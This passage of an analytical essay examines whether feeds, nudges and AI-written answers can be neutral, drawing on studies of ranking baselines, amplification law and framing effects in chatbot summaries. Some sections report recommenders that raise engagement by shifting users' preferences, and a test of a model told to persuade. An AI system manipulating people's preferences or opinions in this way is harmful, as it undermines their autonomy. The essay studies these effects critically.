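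He also cites Maier and colleagues as arguing that no evidence for nudges remains. That supports his argument about labels and rewording, but not about defaults, his main case, because the corrected results for structure nudges were inconclusive. In the same paper, he writes that researchers have "pervasively documented" differences between asking people which option they accept and asking which they reject, so at least some equivalent wordings lead to different choices.

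The government trials support Koralus's claim better than the sources he cites do. Officials designed those letters and emails to change behaviour, yet on average they changed what only 1.4 people in every 100 did. Choosing between two wordings that nobody picked for their effect would presumably make less difference. That inference concerns averages, as Koralus's own claim does. Nobody knows what proportion of possible rewordings make a difference, because researchers mostly test the ones they expect to matter. Koralus is probably right about many wordings, but anyone relying on his claim in a particular case would need to test it there.

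### Showing that two arrangements are close enough

Two arrangements can have different effects even if a study finds no difference between them, because a small study can easily miss a large effect. For instance, the average change in deceased organ donors was not statistically significant, but the interval around it ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 18%, so the choice of default may still affect deceased donation.

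An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that two arrangements differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. She then randomly assigns people to the two arrangements and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, she can call the arrangements equivalent for practical purposes. When the true difference is as large as the margin, the risk of reaching that conclusion is at most about 5%. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

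Suppose a company compares two wordings of an answer and sets a margin of 2 percentage points. About half the users choose option A under each wording, and the observed difference is half a point. The table shows what the company could conclude if the group for each wording were the size typical of an academic study, the size typical of a government trial, or a million users.

| Users per wording | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Clearly different from zero? | Within the 2-point margin? |
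|---|---|---|---|
| 484 | −4.8 to 5.8 | No | Not shown |
| 10,006 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 484 users per wording, the company has found no effect but can't rule out one of 5 points. With a million per wording, it knows that the wording has an effect and that the effect is small. Practical neutrality in this sense allows for some influence, so it doesn't refute the claim that any two arrangements differ, but it does remove most of the claim's practical importance in the case tested.

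The margin needs its own justification. If 10 million people use an assistant, a difference of 2 percentage points changes the outcome for 200,000 of them. That may be acceptable when people are choosing kettles, but it could decide a close referendum. The company also benefits from a wide margin, so a regulator should make the company commit to one before it sees the results.

An equivalence test on totals would also miss the effect of the "most popular" label in the earlier example, because 15 users switched each way and the totals stayed the same. The company could repeat the test within groups it named in advance, such as new and experienced users, but each group would have to be large enough to give a narrow interval. Even then, opposite effects could cancel out within a group.

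The result covers only the versions tested. Small rewordings can have surprising effects on language models as well as people. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* that some models followed a default under one wording and almost ignored it under another. Also, two wordings may differ from each other even if each is equivalent to a third. If 50% of users choose A under the first wording, 51.5% under the second and 53% under the third, each wording is within 2 points of its neighbour, but the first and third are 3 points apart. A company that tested each new version only against the previous one could shift its users' choices a long way without failing a test.

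Two equivalent arrangements can also bias people in the same direction. If both wordings describe A first, their results may be almost identical because both favour A to the same degree. The company could detect this only by including a version that describes B first.

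## Rankings and the search for a neutral feed

A shopping assistant can list five kettles in 120 different orders, and whichever kettle comes first will get more attention than it would have at the bottom. Researchers call this position bias. People start at the top of a list and often stop before the end, and some take a high place as a sign of quality. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, cite research in which the order of search engine results influenced people's behaviour and political beliefs.

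A simple model of position bias splits a click into two steps: the user notices an item, then likes it enough to click. Suppose 80% of users notice the first kettle in a list, 40% notice the fifth, and half of those who notice each kettle click on it. The first kettle then gets clicks from 40% of users and the fifth from 20%, although people like them equally. A company that treated clicks as a measure of what people want would conclude that the first kettle was twice as popular. It would keep that kettle at the top, and the clicks it got there the next month would seem to confirm the ranking.

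Social media feeds have the same problem on a larger scale, because they leave out far more than they show. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich describe the usual method in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A lightweight model or a set of rules first picks candidate posts. A second model scores them by their likely relevance to the user, and the feed shows them in order of score. Users have time for only so many posts, so showing more of one kind means showing less of another. Every feed therefore favours something, but critics of these scoring models have often suggested that a simpler order could serve as a neutral baseline.

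### What each order rewards

The most popular candidate for a neutral feed is newest first, also called reverse chronological order. Suppose a user follows a newspaper that posts 18 times a day and a friend who posts twice, both at random times. When she opens the app, there is a 90% chance that the newspaper wrote the top post. If the newspaper doubles its output, the chance rises to about 95%, though she is no more interested in it than before. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022) that newest first rewards accounts that post more often. They add that it offers no defence against spam and can show a higher proportion of "borderline" content than more sophisticated rankings.

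Data from X, formerly Twitter, show how much the order of posts can matter. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% of those in the algorithmic feed, which also includes accounts the user does not follow. The researchers say the algorithm demotes news organisations. Someone who took the algorithmic feed as the baseline could equally say the chronological feed promotes them, perhaps because newsrooms post all day.

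Sorting by popularity favours whatever was popular first. Suppose two equally good videos have 10 and 9 views, and the page lists the one with more views first. If 40% of visitors watch the top video and 20% watch the lower one, then after 100 visitors the counts are 50 and 29, and a lead of one view has grown to 21. Popularity also favours majority tastes, so a video that a tenth of users would love may never reach them. Sorting by average rating avoids counting views but can put an item with a single five-star review above one with a thousand good reviews.

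A designer who orders the feed at random still has to choose whether to give each post or each account an equal chance of the top place. Picking one of the day's 20 posts at random rewards frequent posting, so the newspaper again has a 90% chance of the top place. If the app instead picks one of the two accounts at random and then one of that account's posts, the newspaper's chance falls to 50%.

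A feed limited to friends or followed accounts still depends on the designer's choices, even though it seems to leave the selection to the user. It rewards people who already have large networks, and the designer must still decide whose posts to include and how to order them. Stray and colleagues point out that a designer at Facebook would have to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts on which the user's friends have commented. Such a feed makes even less sense for YouTube or Spotify, where many people follow few accounts. Stray and colleagues think a chronological list of every new item would be essentially useless there.

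### Amplified compared with what?

Critics of ranked feeds often say that an algorithm "amplifies" certain posts. By 2022 the word had appeared in several bills in the US Congress and in drafts of the EU's Digital Services Act, none of which defined it precisely. Stray and colleagues imagined a judge who had to decide whether a platform had amplified a defamatory post, and found three meanings of the word in use.

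Sometimes "amplified" just means "shown". In that sense, a platform amplifies every post it doesn't suppress, and a law against amplifying some kind of content is in effect a law against the content itself. Sometimes the word means that users did not ask for the post or can't tell why they are seeing it. This second meaning needs no baseline, but it is often unclear what someone asked for. If a user searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians, she may or may not have wanted them. People also use recommenders so that they don't have to ask for each item.

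In the remaining sense, a platform amplifies a post if it reaches more people than it would have under a different design. Like a claim about influence, this comparison needs a baseline. Twitter once had a fairly good one, because when it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one. Researchers later compared how far politicians' tweets reached in the two groups. Even with this baseline, the results depended on how they added up the figures. An individual politician's amplification was not associated with party, but the parties' combined amplification could still differ.

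Stray and colleagues think this comparison was reasonable for Twitter but doesn't generalise. A judge could also compare a platform with a standard algorithm from a textbook or with its own previous version. They conclude that none of these is "an obviously natural or impartial point of comparison". They would rather people state the percentage by which a post's reach differs between two systems.

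A year later, in *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) turned this advice into a definition of "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in what a platform distributes when one algorithm replaces another and users' behaviour stays constant. Anyone measuring it has to specify the content and the baseline, separate the algorithm's contribution from that of users, and say what period the result covers. They should count impressions (how often people see the content) rather than likes or shares. Stray and colleagues repeat that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, and they recommend comparing more than two algorithms.

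This approach leaves out the missing number in the example of options A and B and uses only the gap between the two orders, which researchers can measure. It is probably the best anyone can do with a single comparison, but it is hard to carry out. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt to a change. Publishers adapt too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. If a platform gives half its users a new feed, those users still interact with the other half, so the comparison group changes as well.

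Holding users' behaviour constant also excludes much of what matters for manipulation. Suppose a feed gradually gives people a taste for crime stories, and they then click on more of them. Under the definition, the extra clicks would count as the users' doing. This approach is useful for working out how a platform distributes posts, but a regulator who wants to know how the feed has influenced its readers needs to count the change in taste.

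Lum and Lazovich raise a more basic difficulty, that a platform's past behaviour affects the baseline. The main ranking model, search results, content moderation and suggestions about whom to follow all affect which accounts a user follows, and her chronological feed consists of posts from those accounts. They conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system, so switching off the ranking model doesn't remove its influence.

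Suppose an account would have attracted 10% of the follows in some community if the platform had treated everyone alike. After years of favourable suggestions from the platform, it has 30%, and the ranked feed gives it 30% of impressions. If it posts as often as other accounts, a newest-first feed would also give it about 30%. Its amplification relative to the newest-first feed is therefore 30/30, or 1, meaning no amplification, but relative to the 10% it would have had under equal treatment, it is 3.

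Lum and Lazovich show the same effect in a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking shows each user the posts closest to her interests, but gives some accounts an undeserved boost. She follows each account she sees with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the researchers divide the number of impressions the favoured accounts get in the ranked feed by the number they would get in a chronological one. If the boost has stayed the same throughout, the ratio shows no amplification, however large the boost is. If the first 50 rounds were fair and the boost is now large, the ratio is about four. If the boost was large in the past but is now slight, the ratio falls below one, as if the platform were holding those accounts back.

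Real people don't follow accounts at random, as Lum and Lazovich acknowledge, so the size of these errors means little. But the mechanism requires only that a platform's suggestions affect whom people follow. Lum and Lazovich therefore suggest doing without a baseline where possible. For overtly harmful content, researchers can count how many people see it. For fairness, they can measure how unequally a platform distributes impressions between groups, along with how satisfied readers are. Counting works well for incitement to violence, because any exposure is bad, but less well for kettles or ordinary political posts, because people have good reason to see some of them.

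### The baselines that lawmakers chose

Lawmakers have picked baselines while this debate continues. In March 2021, Representative Tom Malinowski introduced the *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (H.R. 2154) in the US House of Representatives. It would have removed large platforms' legal immunity in certain civil rights and terrorism cases if an algorithm had ranked or recommended information directly relevant to the claim. The bill exempted user searches and any order that would be obvious to a reasonable user from the display. Its examples were sorting by time, average rating, number of reviews, views or downloads, and alphabetical or random order.

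Lum and Lazovich treat this list as a guide to what the bill's sponsors might consider neutral. But the test in the bill's text is whether users can see how the order works, and an obvious order can still influence them. Users can see why a brand called Aardvark comes first in an alphabetical list, for example, but it still gets extra clicks for being first. Stray and colleagues add that even a simple rule may not explain what people see, since that also depends on how large numbers of users behave and how they exploit the rule.

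H.R. 2154 died in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced a later bill, the *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), as H.R. 6266 on November 21, 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. The bill would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries and deaths attributable to their recommendation algorithms. Its list of exemptions is shorter than that of H.R. 2154 and includes only chronological sorting and the initial results of a user's search. The bill might also not cover a list of the most viewed posts, because it defines a recommendation-based algorithm as one that uses the user's personal data.

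The EU's Digital Services Act, now in force, requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, roughly the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This version doesn't have to show the newest items first. A list of the most popular videos in the user's country would seem to qualify too, even though ranking by popularity favours some kinds of content over others. The Act therefore gives users an alternative to the personalised feed but doesn't describe that alternative as free of influence.

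A Dutch case shows that how a platform presents this option also matters. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 and describes the case in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The court ordered Meta to let users switch feeds easily where they see them, and to keep their choice when they check their messages or close the app. An appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the penalty for non-compliance. Two months after many users had received the new design, at least 4% still had the old one, but by August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders. Meta has taken the case to the highest court.

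An app that forgets a user's choice of feed puts her back on the personalised default every time she returns. A right to another feed is less useful if she has to exercise it several times a day. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default, before the study began. Some of them no doubt preferred it, so we can't tell from this figure how much the default mattered.

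*The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) describes a ruling of 16 September 2026 in which a German court in Frankfurt held Meta liable over scam content that impersonated a financial education platform. The court found that Meta's advertising auctions and feed algorithms gave it control over distribution, so it could not rely on the legal protection for companies that merely host other people's posts. Providers that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users" can keep that protection, and the court thought that purely chronological feeds, such as those of the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky, would probably qualify.

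Hof notes that Bluesky has offered a personalised feed and a choice of custom algorithms since 2023. He still thinks the court's reasoning is sound, because a user who picks an algorithm has also made a choice. On this reading, what matters is who controls the selection, much the same test Schmidt applies to government nudges. But this test doesn't answer Lum and Lazovich, since a platform that suggests whom to follow influences what its users select.

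The European rules may soon apply to more than feeds. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It is unclear what a version without profiling would mean for a chatbot's answers.

### A random feed in place of no recommender

Doing nothing is not a workable baseline for a recommender, because a recommender that did nothing would show an empty page. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed using the preference changes that would have happened "naturally" as the baseline instead. They wanted to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company released it, and to flag changes that differed a lot from that baseline.

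Their ideal of a natural change involves an "omniscient" user, who can access and process all the content there is, rather than a small, biased selection, and has full control over how her preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximate her with a user who gets random selections. They argue that random selections at least remove the recommender's agency, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

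The omniscient user sees everything and picks what she wants, while the other user sees only a few randomly selected items and picks the best of those. The ideal was meant to remove both the recommender's aim and the small selection, but random selection removes only the aim.

To measure how far a recommender moves people from the natural path, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, and the item she chooses as another list, *x*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to her, written *x* · *u*. The distance is then the expected value of this sum over all time steps:

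*D* = Σ (*x* · *u*<sub>recommender</sub> − *x* · *u*<sub>random</sub>)

Both terms measure the value of the items she chose under the recommender being tested. The first uses the preferences she developed under that recommender, and the second uses the preferences she would have developed under random selections. If she values a month's choices at a total of 8, but would have valued the same choices at 3 after a month of random selections, the distance is 5. A large distance means that the recommender has shifted her preferences toward what it shows her. The measure misses changes in taste that don't affect how much she values the items she chose. It can also be negative, so it is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense.

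Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they could know exactly. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with a long-horizon one, which maximises it over the whole interaction and so can gain by changing what users like. They then trained another long-horizon recommender that also had to do well by users' initial preferences and their natural ones. The last column below gives *D*, the first figure minus the second.

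| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices valued by natural preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but only by moving users to preferences they would not otherwise have had. Judged by users' natural preferences, its choices had negative value. The penalty removed most of the gap between the users' preferences and their natural ones, but reduced engagement by about 30%. However, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users more predictable in some regions than in others, so that a system could gain by manipulating preferences. They say that not all real settings will have that property and that they can't guarantee the same results with real users.

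The random recommender also changed its users in the simulation. The researchers assumed that people drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. People who get random selections form expectations too, and on average they drifted in the opposite direction from users of the other two systems. The model therefore treats one kind of drift as natural and penalises another, although in both cases people are adapting to what a recommender shows them.

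Carroll and colleagues presented their measures as preliminary and warned that the measures would penalise some harmless systems. Stray and colleagues later listed a random feed as one of several useful benchmarks, without treating it as more neutral than the others.

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested a random feed on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which she calls TipTop. From February 2023 until the end of the year, 2 million randomly chosen users got a feed without personalisation, and she compared them with 6 million who kept the usual one. Her main analysis covers about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts on average, as rated by an automated classifier. They also spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about two and a half hours from nearly seven.

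The average combines opposite effects on different users. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 38 toxic posts in a month on the usual feed and 49% fewer on the random feed. For those who had seen the least, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13. If the random feed is the baseline, TipTop's algorithm roughly doubled the first group's exposure to toxic posts and reduced the second group's. The random feed gave both groups a mix of posts closer to the platform's average, which was new to each group.

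TipTop's method made this almost inevitable. Its algorithm represents each user as a set of preference weights, and for the random group the engineers replaced these with random weights close to the average for ordinary users. So the "random" feed still depended on what the algorithm had learned about everyone else. A lottery over all posts would have avoided that dependence, but users would then have seen whatever mix creators produced, and creators produce what the usual algorithm rewards.

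Kalra found less evidence that the random feed changed what people thought. Their political attitudes afterwards did not differ detectably from those of other users, and she could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. But people did change their behaviour to get around the random feed. They were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and the users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms.

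### Swapping one feed for another

Researchers can also compare two feeds directly without calling either neutral. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

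The proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. It is equally accurate to say that the algorithm cut such content by 41%, with the chronological feed as the baseline, or that chronological ordering raised it by about 69%, with the algorithmic feed as the baseline.

The comparison feed also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The periods don't match exactly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently,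 so we can't tell from this how much of the 40.9% was due to the emergency changes. But anyone who uses "the platform's normal algorithm" as a baseline has to specify which week's version they mean.

The lack of any effect on attitudes seemed to suggest that feed algorithms have little political influence. Another experiment on the two platforms in 2020 seemed to suggest the same. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports that cutting content from untrustworthy sources in people's feeds by about 70% had no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

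These experiments switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it, often for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active X users in the US and randomly assigned each to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some of them and off for some of the others. The table shows how each switch changed four outcomes, in percentage points, compared with similar users whose feed stayed the same.

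| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If switching it off had the opposite effect, the estimate would have been −0.12. It was 0.02, with an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the reported significance. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how hostile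 they felt towards the other side.

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts from conservative activists, some users began to follow those accounts, and those who later switched to the chronological feed kept following them. Gauthier and colleagues checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. Among people whose algorithm the researchers had switched on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had stayed chronological, an increase of 60%. One would expect this from Lum and Lazovich's simulation, and it happened to real users within seven weeks.

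The asymmetry may also have arisen because the people who began with the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and their reasons for choosing it may have made them more sensitive to a change of feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The changes in opinion also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. The study covers one platform in one summer, so other feeds may favour a different side or none.

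If the effect persists after people switch back, finding no change after switching an algorithm off is weak evidence that it never influenced anyone. The Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 may have formed their opinions and chosen which accounts to follow under the algorithm, then kept both when it was switched off. Similarly, the option in the Digital Services Act lets people leave a personalised feed, but it doesn't give them the list of accounts they would have followed without one.

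The asymmetry also makes it harder to compare two arrangements. In the example of options A and B, each user chose once, and the gap between the two lists was 30 points whichever list was the baseline. On X, the gap between the same two feeds was 0.12 standard deviations for one group and about zero for the other. A researcher who wants to use the chronological feed as a baseline therefore has to specify what its users saw before. She could assign new users to either feed at sign-up and keep them there, much as Twitter did with the 1% of users it left on the old timeline. But the new users would still read posts by people who had learned what the ranked feed promotes.

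## The wording of answers

The posts in a feed exist before anyone ranks them, so researchers can change only their order. But a prose answer doesn't exist until the AI system chooses the words. To write even two sentences, it has to select facts, order them, name things and adopt a tone, and no answer would remain if all those choices were removed.

### Three accurate answers

Suppose a city council plans to charge people £8 for each day they drive into the centre. It expects this to reduce the number of cars there by 15%, and it will spend the income on buses. Someone who drives in on 220 days a year would pay £1,760. The council calls the plan a congestion charge, supporters call it a clean-air charge and opponents call it a driving tax. When a resident asks what the plan would mean for the city, an assistant could give any of these answers:

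1. "The clean-air charge should take 15% of cars out of the centre and bring in money for buses. Drivers will contribute £8 a day."
2. "The driving tax will cost some commuters £1,760 a year. The council hopes that it will reduce traffic in the centre by 15%."
3. "The congestion charge will be £8 a day, or £1,760 a year for someone who drives in on 220 days. The council expects 15% fewer cars in the centre and will spend the income on buses."

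All three answers are accurate. The first begins with the benefits and gives the cost by the day, while the second begins with the cost, gives it by the year and leaves out the buses. The third also puts the cost first, although it seems neutral because it includes everything in the other two. Its phrase "congestion charge" also names the problem that the council says it is solving. Swapping the third answer's two sentences would produce a fourth that seems just as neutral.

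For a regular commuter, £8 a day and £1,760 a year are the same charge, so accepting one and rejecting the other would be a framing effect. But a resident who supports the plan only after hearing about the buses has responded to a reason, and even Hausman and Welch, who object to steering, accept influence through facts. However, an assistant can't mention every relevant fact, and the resident can't see what it left out, whereas a shopper can scroll down to the fifth kettle.

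Prose can also be arranged in far more ways than a list of five kettles, which has 120 possible orders. If there are ten relevant facts about the charge and room for four, there are 210 possible selections, each with 24 possible orders, which makes 5,040 outlines before anyone has chosen a word. A developer looking for the least influential answer could test only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Picking one at random would work badly, because a random outline might include a claim and omit the fact that qualifies it.

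### Compared with Wikipedia

Every answer has to be worded somehow, so experiments on AI text have to compare it with other text or with no text. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared it with Wikipedia. They asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. They gave it liberal opinions to adopt for a second version and conservative opinions for a third. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

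Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table gives the difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| AI, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
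| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries therefore moved opinion by a tenth of a point, although nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. It was statistically significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it, because it measured opinions just after a single reading session.

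Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise have read it. But its editors also choose facts and words, so their choices could equally explain the tenth-of-a-point difference. The midpoint between the two deliberately slanted versions is about 3.52. The default summaries are roughly 0.05 above it and Wikipedia is roughly 0.05 below, so neither is closer to neutral by that standard. But the midpoint is no better as a neutral baseline, because the liberal and conservative instructions may not have been equally strong. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning.

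### Compared with the original text

A summary has a more obvious baseline, which is the text it summarises. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The abstract of the underlying paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

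The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the framing drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so the experiment shows how much a summary can affect buyers, but not how much a typical one does. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that typical summaries may even have the opposite effect. Four fairly small or old models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model classified each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The most common change, from positive to neutral, occurred in 6% to 7% of the summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth. If such changes affect purchases at all, they presumably reduce them.

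A change in tone is not always a distortion, either. In one of their examples, a reviewer praises a tablet's price and apps, complains about its storage and ends by saying that she is returning it. The classifier rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative. Since she was returning the tablet, a shopper might learn her opinion of it more quickly from the summary.

Alessa and colleagues also tried to make the summaries more faithful, and found that different kinds of faithfulness conflict. When they told one model to be unbiased and preserve the tone, the share of Amazon summaries that changed the framing rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. Giving the beginning, middle and end of each review equal space brought the summaries closer to the reviews overall, but the share that matched the beginning much better than the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. So even with the source text as a baseline,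 a developer has to decide which departures from it matter most.

News summaries can also be more even-handed than the articles they replace. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared 13,777 articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets with summaries by three AI browsers, and found that the summaries were broadly accurate and less politically biased. This change to what the journalist wrote may suit a reader who wants facts but not one who chose a newspaper for its outlook.

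### Compared with no AI text

A comparison group that reads no AI text sounds most like an influence-free baseline. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. The researchers slanted the summaries on purpose, so the results show how a choice of emphasis can affect readers, not how search engines' summaries usually affect them.

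Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits became more favourable (*d* = 0.25) and those who read about harms became less favourable (*d* = −0.27), so the group without a summary was close to the middle. On support for related policies, however, that group was much closer to the one that had read about benefits, with effects of 0.04 and −0.23. Perhaps only the emphasis on harms influenced policy support, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The people without a summary were still reading search results, which somebody wrote and which had to be in some order.

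A summary that stressed harms also changed attitudes more when it was at the top of the page than in the middle (*d* = 0.17). Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference for the summary that stressed benefits, so the effect of a position may depend on the content placed there.

Studies of writing assistants often compare people who have one with people who write without help. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, in which people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an assistant that completed their sentences and was designed to favour one side. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to that side, on a five-point scale, than the views of people who wrote alone. People who had rejected every suggestion also shifted.

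*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports that the assistant influenced 2,582 participants more than similar arguments did as ordinary text, according to the abstract on beSpacific. Reading the arguments therefore explains only part of the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another part. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could not judge ideas it had not shown them. An assistant without a slant might have less effect, and the paper limits its strongest conclusions to opinionated assistants.

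Sometimes the comparison group reads persuasive material too. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They told the model to argue for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The control group instead read information cards, which the researchers had also chosen to favour one side. This is a good way to measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. But if the model had been no more effective than the cards, it could still have changed many people's minds, because the cards might have done so too.

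### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. A developer could aim for this even though every answer has some wording, but they argue that it is impossible. One reason they give is that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Another is that a moderate view is also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. There are also technical obstacles, because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a particular user a slanted answer.

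The first of these arguments shows only that neutrality has some moral content, since someone can value tolerance without favouring either side in a dispute about parking. The point about moderate views is more useful in practice, because it rules out having an assistant recommend the compromise. In the example of the council's plan, a charge of £4 would be halfway between the plan and no charge, but recommending it would still be taking a position.

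The paper proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the systems in use. The paper also rates each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over the information she gets. The last column of the table lists the qualities that each technique lacks, according to the paper.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | What it lacks |
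|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Usefulness, user control |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving a related reply that doesn't answer the question | Clarity, user control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | Answering, and labelling the answer's bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Giving much the same answer whatever the system knows about the user | User control |
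| System | Reflective neutrality | Giving each user a system that shares her leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Disclosing the system's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems that answer differently | Safety, clarity |

Some of these kinds of neutrality still allow a lot of influence. An assistant that called the council's plan a driving tax in every conversation would satisfy uniform neutrality. Reflective neutrality treats users alike in that each hears her own side, which may make all of them more certain. Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what most people mean by a balanced answer, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is contentious, and that presenting a weak view beside a strong one can mislead people about how credible the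 weak one is.

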